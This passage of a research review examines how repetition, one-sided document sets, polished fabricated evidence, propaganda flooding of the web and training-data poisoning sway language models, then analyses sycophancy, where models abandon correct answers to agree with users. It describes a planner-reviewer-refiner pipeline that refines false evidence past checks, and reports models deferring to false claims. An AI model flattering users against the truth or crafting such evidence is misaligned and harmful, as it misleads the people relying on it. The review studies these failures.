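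Bouleimen and colleagues tested four more recent models on the same 100 statements in a simulated social media feed. The model played a user who saw five feeds of four posts each and could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. One statement appeared in all five feeds. The model then rated that statement and three new ones for one of the four attributes, on a seven-point scale. Repeating this with many combinations of statements and feeds produced 336,000 ratings. The table gives the average difference in ratings between repeated and new statements.

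| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues find that repeating a statement affected four models differently. Repetition raised Gemma's ratings of truth more than its ratings of any other attribute, which they classify as a genuine illusory truth effect. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on every attribute, most of all importance. The researchers attribute this to mere exposure, the tendency to rate familiar things more highly in general. Llama rated repeated statements as slightly truer but less important, interesting and cheerful. For GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, repetition had no statistically significant effect on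 ratings of truth or importance, but it lowered ratings of interest.

The difference between Gemma and Qwen is less clear than these labels suggest. In a simpler analysis in the same paper, which estimates the effect for a statement in the middle of the scale, repetition raised Gemma's importance ratings by about as much as its truth ratings (0.88 and 0.87 points). The ratings also provide less independent evidence than their number implies, because the team ran every combination three times and got practically identical ratings each time. The other posts in the feed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the choice of statement did. It is still informative that repetition had no effect on GPT-5 nano's truth ratings, because the same procedure raised truth ratings by about one point in two other models.

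### Why repetition has such different effects

Some of these findings seem to conflict. In Hu and Qu's small models, six copies of a wrong answer made two-thirds of correct answers wrong. Yet some answers don't change even after a thousand copies, and five appearances in a feed did not change GPT-5 nano's truth ratings. The results are compatible if repetition influences a model only up to a limit. Whether it flips an answer then depends on how firmly the model held that answer and on how high the limit is for that sentence, question and model. This also fits Hu and Qu's finding that repeating an option that did not exist had little effect.

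The tasks also require different responses. In a quiz, repeating "'Five' is true" gives the model a possible answer just before it has to respond, and it can copy that answer without rating the claim as any more credible. In the simulated feed, the model had to rate the repeated statement, so copying it would not have produced a rating. GPT-5 nano's result therefore does not show that it would resist a wrong answer repeated after a quiz question, and a model that gives the repeated answer in a quiz does not necessarily show the illusory truth effect.

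Unlike a copy, each new example can narrow down what the pattern is. But the effect of new examples must eventually reach a ceiling too. If a model's internal values stay within bounds, as Hu and colleagues assume, the log-odds it can produce are also bounded, whatever the context contains. The formula from Bigelow and colleagues has no such bound, so it can only hold over a limited range. Within that range, new examples can still have a much larger effect than copies. In the invented cases above, going from 20 to 100 copies adds at most 0.64 to the gap, while going from 20 to 100 examples adds about 4.9 to the log-odds.

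Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. The averaging argument does not depend on size, so repetition should level off in any model that meets its assumptions. But developers of closed models seldom publish enough detail to check whether theirs do, and the theorem gives no general estimate of how high the ceiling is. Results from small models are also a poor basis for guessing how larger ones behave. In *When More Becomes Less*, the fall in probability after the peak did not steadily increase or decrease with size. Among the Qwen2.5 base models, it was largest in those with 14 billion and 1.5 billion weights. Training also made a difference, as the fall was larger in the 7-billion-weight model trained to follow instructions than in its base version.

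Larger models may start with firmer answers, so the same push would be less likely to flip them. The larger models that Dutta and colleagues tested gave up fewer correct answers under scripted pressure, but those messages varied instead of repeating one sentence. Leading models also often write out their reasoning before answering, whereas Hu and colleagues had theirs answer immediately with a letter or a short phrase. Written reasoning adds new text between the copies and the answer, and that text may restate the question or take up the repeated claim. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed closing cue.

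## Many documents on one side

When many documents favour one answer, models give weight even to documents that add nothing new. But one persuasive document often produces most of the effect.

### Paraphrases and distinct documents

Naphade's dataset of opposing web documents, GroupQA, provides the most direct test. GPT-4o wrote yes-or-no questions on 95 topics, from volcanology to etiquette, choosing ones that people answer differently online. The finished set has 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents, an average of 4.5 for "yes" and 4.7 for "no" per question.

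Four models first answered without any documents, then received up to ten documents that all opposed their answer. In one condition, each document came from a different web page. In the other, an OpenAI model wrote all the documents as paraphrases of a single page. The results below come from a random subset of 200 questions. The last two columns give the average number of documents needed to flip an answer, counting only the answers that flipped.

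| Model | Flipped by distinct documents | Flipped by paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct documents in every model, by 6 to 12 percentage points, but more of them were needed. In Llama, distinct documents were more effective when there were only one or two, and paraphrases overtook them as the number of documents grew.

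When Llama's answer flipped, it took an average of 1.27 documents. Every flip takes at least one document, so at least 73% of the flips must have come with the first. One opposing web page was therefore enough to change Llama's answer on nearly half of the questions.

### Whether models mistake repetition for consensus

Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus when the context is long. But a model that mistook ten paraphrases for ten independent documents would be influenced equally by both. Paraphrases would need some further advantage to have a larger effect.

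The paraphrases may have had an advantage because many of the distinct documents were poor. The models that labelled the documents rated 75% of them as weak, the lowest of three grades for the citations, data and expert testimony they contained. On the question of whether the diamond industry helps the economies of mining regions, one paragraph labelled "no" is just a bibliography entry for an article about diamond mining and rice farming in Liberia. If the paraphrased page made a reasonable argument, every paraphrase repeated it, while the next distinct document might contain no argument.

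The paraphrases may also have outnumbered the distinct documents. The average question has fewer than five documents on each side, but a model can write any number of paraphrases. If the distinct documents ran out first, the paraphrases had more chances to flip an answer.

Paraphrases by a language model may also be clearer than text scraped from a web page. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred information generated by language models. But clarity can't be the whole explanation, because it should give even a single paraphrase an advantage, and in Llama one or two distinct documents worked better. Chance may also have contributed, since with 200 questions a rate near 70% is uncertain by about six points in either direction. All four models differed in the same direction, though, which is some reassurance.

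Naphade's conclusion is still partly right. Paraphrases of one paragraph share its facts and examples, so the later ones should have added almost nothing, even without source information, yet they kept flipping answers. The evidence that paraphrases sway models more than independent documents do is much weaker, and *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* found the opposite for documents that supported the correct answer. A fairer test would use one model to rewrite all the documents, including the independent ones, and would match them for strength.

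When Naphade asked models for probabilities instead of a plain yes or no, Naphade also told them to answer "based only on the information provided". A model that follows this instruction should set aside what it learned in training, so a large shift towards a one-sided set of documents is partly due to the prompt.

### Documents on both sides and their order

One-sided sets of documents are unusual in GroupQA. When the models received all the documents for a question, usually about half on each side, they changed between 10% (Qwen) and 22% (Gemini) of their answers. Llama's final answers agreed with the majority of the documents on 69% of questions, but this is weak evidence that it counted them. Only 12% of its answers changed, so it must have agreed with the majority on roughly 57% or more before it received any documents.

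In another test, Naphade gave the models one document on each side before adding more. Flipping an answer then took more documents, and fewer answers flipped. Some of this would be expected even if a model weighed repetition exactly as before, because the supporting document widens the margin the other side has to overcome. But the relative influence of paraphrases and distinct documents also changed. In Llama, additional paraphrases lost their effect sooner than additional distinct documents did, though paraphrases still influenced some smaller models more in certain cases.

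The order of the documents had a small effect. Llama was 3.5 percentage points more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting that answer came first. Ni found a much larger effect of position.

A large number of documents can also make a model overlook a correct one. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) placed a passage containing the answer among about 20,000 tokens of related text that did not contain it. The four models with published baselines answered at least 96% of biomedical questions correctly from the passage alone. With the related text added, models did worse when the passage was short, and placing the passage late in the input reduced accuracy more for short passages. This is forgetting rather than steering by volume, but a large set of documents favoring one answer could cause both, by steering the model toward that answer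 and making it overlook a brief correction.

### Fabricated evidence

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of evidence from its amount. Its test, MisBelief, has 4,800 false claims in eight areas, including health, technology and sport. GPT-4.1 created each claim by distorting a real news article. Easy claims openly contradict the facts, medium claims mix accurate context with invented details, and hard claims stay close to the article but change its conclusion with a small shift or omission.

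Language models then fabricated several pieces of evidence for each claim. A "planner" drafted them, a "reviewer" looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a "refiner" rewrote the pieces to remove those conflicts. The tested models rated how strongly they believed each claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table shows the average ratings for hard claims.

| Model | No evidence | First drafts | One round of refinement | Three rounds |
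|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

Several unrefined drafts changed the average ratings by about 0.2 points at most, and lowered them in three of the models. One round of refinement, which improved the pieces without adding more of them, then raised the ratings by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

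When Wan and colleagues varied the number of pieces of evidence, one refined piece raised GPT-5's belief by 85%. Each further piece added less, and the full set raised it by about 120%. Adding more pieces of poor evidence had almost no effect.

The percentages make the change look larger than it is, because the scale starts at 1. GPT-5's belief in easy claims rose by 140%, from 1.19 to 2.86, but this is still slightly below the neutral midpoint.

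It's also unclear how much of the change was a mistake. Human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible. Coherent news reports usually accompany true claims, so a reader should believe a claim more after seeing one. The experts rated only the evidence, so their ratings do not show that they would have believed the claims too. Testing whether the models are too trusting would require comparing their responses to equally polished evidence for true and false claims, but the main experiments used only false claims.

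The models also had no sign that someone had revised the evidence to get past a reviewer. When a second model prefaced each piece of evidence with a note about its likely intent, GPT-5's belief in hard claims fell from 3.91 to as low as 2.81, though such a note comes close to supplying the conclusion.

The consequences can be serious even if the shift is understandable. Wan and colleagues asked models for advice in 800 cases, on questions such as "Do I need to get vaccinated?". The fabricated evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 38% of Qwen2.5 72B's. Models have learned from a large body of research on questions like vaccination, so a few polished reports should make very little difference.

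The paper also claims that reasoning makes models more susceptible. This claim is based only on Qwen-turbo, which gave ratings about 23% higher with reasoning on than off. The comparison is fair, but one model is too few to establish a general rule.

The two studies appear to disagree about model size. Naphade tested ten Llama and Qwen models on 100 questions and found that documents shifted the answers of larger models less. The fitted curve is

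average shift in probability = 0.180 × (billions of weights)^(−0.097),

which falls from 0.18 for a model with 1 billion weights to 0.12 for one with 70 billion. So a model 70 times larger moves about a third less, which is a modest difference. Naphade also reports that DeepSeek-R1-8B moved ten times as much as Llama 3.1 70B. But the two figures behind this comparison, 0.075 and 0.0074, almost match the change in each model's average probability of "yes". Shifts towards "yes" and towards "no" cancel out in that average, so Llama's individual answers probably moved much more than 0.0074.

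In Wan and colleagues' results, the evidence moved Qwen2.5 72B's ratings less than Qwen2.5 32B's, which agrees with GroupQA. On hard claims, it raised the larger model's rating by 1.29 points and the smaller one's by 1.79, and the difference had the same direction on easy and medium claims. The paper nevertheless concludes that larger models can be more susceptible, because the 72B model's final ratings were 4.8% higher, but that model also started higher.

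### Majority against credibility

Early studies of conflicting documents used models that are now outdated. Naphade reports that Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) paired one document supporting an answer with one opposing it, so their study could not show the effect of having more documents on one side. Schuster et al. report that Xie et al. (2024) and Jin et al. (2024) both found that models tend to follow the majority, and that Xie et al. also found that models prefer documents that agree with what they have already learned.

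Schuster and colleagues also tested the effect of popularity in their experiment with conflicting tables, in which repetition could outweigh the type of source. All 13 models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. An account's number of followers is a poor guide to whether it has a building's height right, so this is another way in which models can treat quantity as evidence.

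The models also rarely declined to choose. Without source information, nothing in the prompt showed which table was correct. But when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it less than half of the probability. The three OLMo 2 models gave it 1% or less, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%. Weak cues such as repetition could have more influence on a model that answers without good grounds.

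Models do not always follow the majority. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated some quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In one example, the consensus was about 82% and a single analyst said 49%. They scored each model's own estimate as 0 if it matched the consensus and 1 if it matched the dissenter.

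A dissenter who gave only a number had almost no influence. When the dissenter also described a sensible method and gave valid statistics, the average score was 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.58 for GPT-5.4, but only 0.24 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the example, a score of 0.68 corresponds to an estimate of about 60%. One source with a described method could therefore outweigh several that agreed, which is appropriate if the method is sound.

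The models did not check whether the dissenting analyst's claim was sound. In another version, the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. The sample had 2,400 customers, which gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the reported margin of 0.03 was impossibly small. Averaged over this and two other scenarios with impossible statistics, the dissenter's influence hardly changed for Opus 4.5 (0.67) and fell only to 0.48 for GPT-5.4. Yet all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the analyst's claim by itself.

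Pradhan and Goley infer that models have this ability but do not use it when they combine several sources. However, the comparison changed both the number of claims and the prompt, which asked for a statistical review only in the single-claim case. When the researchers asked for such checks in the group chat, Opus 4.5 gave much less weight to the impossible statistics (a drop of 0.24) and only slightly less to the valid ones (0.05). Other models discounted both about equally. So at least one model could apply its knowledge to conflicting sources when prompted. Without such a prompt, the appearance of rigour could count for more than agreement between sources.

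### Flooding the open web

The Pravda network is the best-known attempt to fill the web with one side of a story. Its roughly 150 websites republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, reported in its audit *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network's main English-language site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, so NewsGuard concluded that the articles were meant to influence AI systems rather than human readers.

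NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a prompt designed to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around safeguards. Of the 450 responses, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Responses that repeated a claim with a caveat counted as repeating it.

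These results do not show that the chatbots repeated false claims because the Pravda network published so much. Only 56 responses linked to the network's false stories, and some of those refuted the claim. About 151 responses repeated a claim, so at least 95 did so without linking to a Pravda story. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which may explain some of the missing links, but other responses may have drawn on different websites or followed a leading question.

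Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues offered another explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They repeatedly gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on Kremlin disinformation, from both Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 responses. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. The links appeared in answers to narrow prompts, either NewsGuard's or ones the researchers modelled on obscure Pravda stories. The researchers attribute the links to data voids, which are topics that reliable outlets have hardly covered, so searches find whatever else exists.

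The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The 416 responses came from only 13 prompts, and nearly all the links came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot. The two explanations also overlap, because a network can create a data void by inventing a story that nobody else has reported. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial.

A chatbot that searches the web reads only some of the pages on a topic. If the topic has been widely reported, a million extra articles will have little effect unless they crowd out the other results. If it has not, a few pages may be all the chatbot finds. The main problem in such a data void is that the other side is missing, and GroupQA suggests that even one document from that side can make a difference.

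Audits from 2026 fit this account. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets do not cover. Each model repeated the contested claim in about 70% of its answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of those answers, compared with 20% for Mistral. Claude presented it as true in about a fifth of all its answers and Mistral in about a third.

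The two larger sets of questions on better-known topics gave more favourable results. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The chatbots refuted false claims from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time, and failed to challenge a claim less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report that fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the questions were about those narratives, and that the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

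| Audit | Chatbots or models | Responses | Topics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 10 | 450 | 15 false claims, with some prompts designed to mislead | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 4 | 416 | 13 prompts, some broad and some obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, 2026 | 6 | 180 | 15 recent false claims | about 75% refuted the claim |
| GDI, 2026 | 2 | 256 | Topics without mainstream coverage | about 70% repeated the claim, often with a caveat |
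| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 5 | nearly 90,000 | 6,000 questions on Kremlin narratives and Ukraine news | under 10% agreed with the narrative |

The audits count different things as failures, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions they asked. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarming figures mainly to small sets of questions. Their own result is the best available estimate for questions about the war in general, but it is a poor guide to obscure claims, for which GDI's figures are more relevant.

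Chatbots with access to a page's source sometimes identify a common origin. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, Claude reported the claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the Defence Ministry. This is what the Bayesian standard requires. In NPR's experiment, ChatGPT traced the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition to Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Models in GroupQA could not do this because their input did not include sources. Chatbots that have the sources don't do it reliably, however. Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating that Russia controlled the village.

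None of these audits varied only the number of pages on a topic, so none directly measures steering by volume. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. This would be expected if volume matters, but topics with few reliable sources may also be harder for other reasons. GDI came closer to an experiment by blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Pages from those sites appeared for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34), but the sample is too small to rule out an effect.

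Flooding could also influence a model through its training, changing its weights instead of its context. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly two billion pages a month, but it could be a large share of the pages on an obscure topic.

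Pages in the archive do not necessarily influence a model, because developers filter them and remove duplicates. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times, and the model completed it almost word for word. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although the archive had nearly 10,000 of its pages. Completing an article from memory is also different from asserting its claims when asked a question. This model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test could not measure how much Pravda material newer models have absorbed.

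## Sycophancy as deference to the user or as too much trust in the input

A model may adopt a user's false claim because it defers to the user, or because it treats the claim as evidence, much as it would treat a claim on a web page. Researchers usually call both sycophancy, though deference to the user doesn't explain why a model adopts a false claim from a web page. If sycophancy is mainly too much trust in the context, it is closely related to the way the volume of input steers models, and a remedy for one is likely to affect the other.

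### What counts as sycophancy

A model shows factual sycophancy only when it accepts a false claim that it would otherwise have rejected. For example, it might correctly answer C to a multiple-choice question, but switch to B when the user adds "I believe the answer is B". If it would have answered B without that remark, the answer is an ordinary mistake. A user can also convey the belief through a leading question.

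Flattery concerns the user rather than a claim, as when a model praises a weak poem because the user wrote it. Social sycophancy is broader, and *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines it as excessively preserving the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the value people derive from their self-image. A model can preserve face by expressing sympathy or agreement, or by being indirect and avoiding conflict. If someone asks whether it was wrong to miss a friend's wedding and the model offers only reassurance, its reply may be socially sycophantic even if it contains no false statement.

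Research has concentrated on factual claims. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 covered models abandoning a correct, checkable answer for a user's error and 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. Results for one behaviour may not hold for another. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that challenges factual answers, but the least sycophantic on the ELEPHANT benchmark.

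Ye and colleagues also describe Atwell and colleagues' definition, which counts a shift towards the user's position as sycophantic if it is larger than a Bayesian reasoner's would be. The same standard separates steering by volume from a warranted update.

### How training on approval could teach agreement

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people rate agreement highly and models learn to provide it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early support for this approval account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that accuracy could fall by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even if the user added "I'm really not sure". They then examined 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors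 of which response people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful responses.

Training for approval had mixed effects, however. When Sharma and colleagues used the model of human preferences from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two forms of sycophancy became less common. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began.

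In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) should make a model more sycophantic. They start with a user who holds a false belief and two possible responses, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time, the log-odds in its favour are ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

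Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores each response. The difference between two scores should match the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. If the reward model fits the data well, it scores the agreeing response 0.41 higher, so it has learned the raters' bias.

The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores while staying fairly close to its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, the probability of each response is proportional to

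old probability × e^(βr),

where *r* is the response's score and β is the strength of the training. If all agreeing responses have one score and all corrections have another, the odds of agreement become

new odds = old odds × e^(β × gap in scores).

With a gap of 0.41, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The table shows the effect on two invented models, one that often agrees with a false belief and one that rarely does.

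| Strength of training (β) | Agreement if it starts at 20% | Agreement if it starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 65% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 94% | 5.5% |

A modest preference among raters can therefore produce a very sycophantic model, but mainly on questions where the model was already unsure. The strength of the raters' preferences also matters. If raters favour agreement by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten and reject it by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.11. Weak training would then make agreement less common, even though raters preferred it in most comparisons.

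Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring response from larger samples made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

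So the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, which may explain why earlier results were mixed. Training on approval can increase sycophancy on some questions while reducing it on others. The theory also assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks.

### Doubts about the role of approval

Raters might prefer an agreeing response because it seems more supportive, because they share the user's mistake, or because the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, considered this last possibility in three sets of human comparisons. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where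 agreement was appropriate, for example when the user had made a correct factual claim.

There were exceptions. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that people teach models to flatter them. That is a fair description of the data, but they did not train models on these comparisons, and the theory above implies that strong training can turn a weak preference into a large effect.

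Models now often do the rating as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model using instructions that favoured either one of 20 such values or its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions favoured the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it.

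A bigger problem for the approval account is that much sycophancy seems to arise before developers train models on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at successive stages of training in open models and concludes that it arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues argue that previous studies disagreed partly because they relied on flip rates, and find that later training changes how firmly a model holds its answers far more than how strongly the user influences them.

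Different kinds of sycophancy may also appear at different stages of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which a model began to follow suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. In another, base models rarely gave up a correct answer when challenged without an argument, but models did so after later training. Seeking approval is a poor explanation for the early behavior, because the model had only learned to predict text by then, but it remains a plausible explanation for backing down when a user merely objects.

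### User claims as information

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad propose that factual sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, in which the model gives a user's statement more weight than it deserves. They support this with experiments on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

In the main experiment, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. They picked the wrong option that another model considered most plausible and added a statement endorsing it. The statement came from one of these sources:

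- the user ("I believe the answer is ...");
- a third party with no stated expertise, such as a friend of the user;
- an expert, such as a professor of the subject;
- a textbook or other reference work;
- several independent sources in agreement;
- a lookup tool that the model itself had called.

All of these sources led models to adopt wrong answers. Credible sources did so far more often than users, and users more often than the friend or other third party. Results from the lookup tool were particularly influential. Most models shifted nearly as much when the user reported that the tool had returned the same answer, so the claim that a tool had been consulted mattered more than whether it came from the tool or the user.

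Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave its accuracy as 50% instead of 20%, and more often still at 90%. In another test, a user and an external source endorsed different wrong answers to the same question. When the models changed their answer, they switched to the more credible source's answer more often than to the user's, in many cases by a large margin. One would expect the opposite if the models were mainly trying to please the user.

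Some of these changes may have been justified, even though every suggested answer was wrong. Suppose a question has ten options, and a source that is right 90% of the time spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine. The probability that it suggests a given option is 0.9 if that option is correct and about 0.011 if another one is, which gives a likelihood ratio of 81. A model that favours its own answer over the suggested one by 19 to 1 should then switch. If the source is right only 50% of the time, the ratio falls to 9 and the model should keep its answer. The ratio is also 9 if the source is 90% accurate but always picks the same tempting option when it is wrong. The experiment therefore shows that models respond to apparent reliability in the right direction, but not whether they respond by the right amount.

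*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older, smaller models, with about 7 billion weights each, by telling them that the user believed a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, a figure that includes questions they might have got wrong anyway. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference. So a model can be swayed by a user without weighing the user's credibility.

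### Does the audience matter?

A user is both the source of a claim and the audience for the response. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tried to separate these roles. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and might reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim moved answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

The models had understood the difference. They answered questions about who would see the response, and in a separate game they had to choose between an option that earned 0.8 points only if the user saw the response and one that always earned 0.4. The game tested whether models could act on the information about the audience when it mattered.

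But the instructions in both conditions said that the score depended only on factual correctness, so a model that agrees with users in order to be rated highly may have had no reason to do so. The lack of a difference is therefore weak evidence of how such a model would behave when approval counts.

The user's claim changed the models' answers even though they had been told that agreement would earn nothing. This makes it less likely that the models were calculating, as they answered, whether agreement would be rewarded. But training on approval may have made agreement a habit. During such training, a response that agrees can score highly whether or not the model considers who will read it, so the habit could persist with a private grader. A stronger test would add a condition in which the user's rating determines the score and check whether agreement increases.

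Other findings suggest that the information users provide does not fully explain their influence. "I believe the answer is B" moved the frontier models more than a friend's opinion did, though it is hard to see why it should be better evidence. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the small models agreed with an opinion 13.6% more often on average when the user stated it in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to someone else with the same level of expertise.

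Information about the user can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages in which fictional users invited agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Adding a different user's profile made little difference. A profile is usually better evidence of what the user would like to hear than of whether a claim is true, though it may occasionally bear on the claim, for example if it shows that the user is a doctor and the claim is medical. The messages also covered moral questions and users' views of themselves, so the result applies to more than factual sycophancy.

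### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Behaviour can look similar without having the same cause inside the model. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad therefore looked for the weights that support sycophancy in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user. For every candidate weight, they estimated how much less likely the sycophantic responses would become if the weight were zero. The estimate is

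−*w* × (change in loss per unit change in *w*),

where *w* is the weight and the loss is higher when the response is less likely. They excluded weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. This is about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

On new questions with the same kinds of user pressure, Llama's flip rate fell from 57% to 38% and Qwen's from 51% to 29%. Setting 1,000 randomly chosen weights of similar size to zero had almost no effect. Most general abilities changed little, and the models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt.

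Pruning also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, although the researchers had not used any such sources to choose which weights to prune. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds towards the answer it supported.

| Model and claim | Before pruning | After pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, false claim from a user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama, correct claim from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
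| Qwen, false claim from a user | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen, correct claim from a reliable source | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

In Llama, the treatment weakened useful corrections more than it weakened the influence of false user claims. In Qwen, it weakened the influence of false claims more. The two behaviours are therefore linked in both models, but it may be possible to separate them because they do not always weaken by the same amount.

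As a further check, the team chose 1,000 weights again using only claims from reliable sources. Of these, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama had also been chosen for sycophancy. When the team repeated the selection for sycophancy with different examples, the overlap was 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, so the method does not find exactly the same weights even for the same behaviour. Weights chosen for recalling facts overlapped with those for sycophancy by only about 1%.

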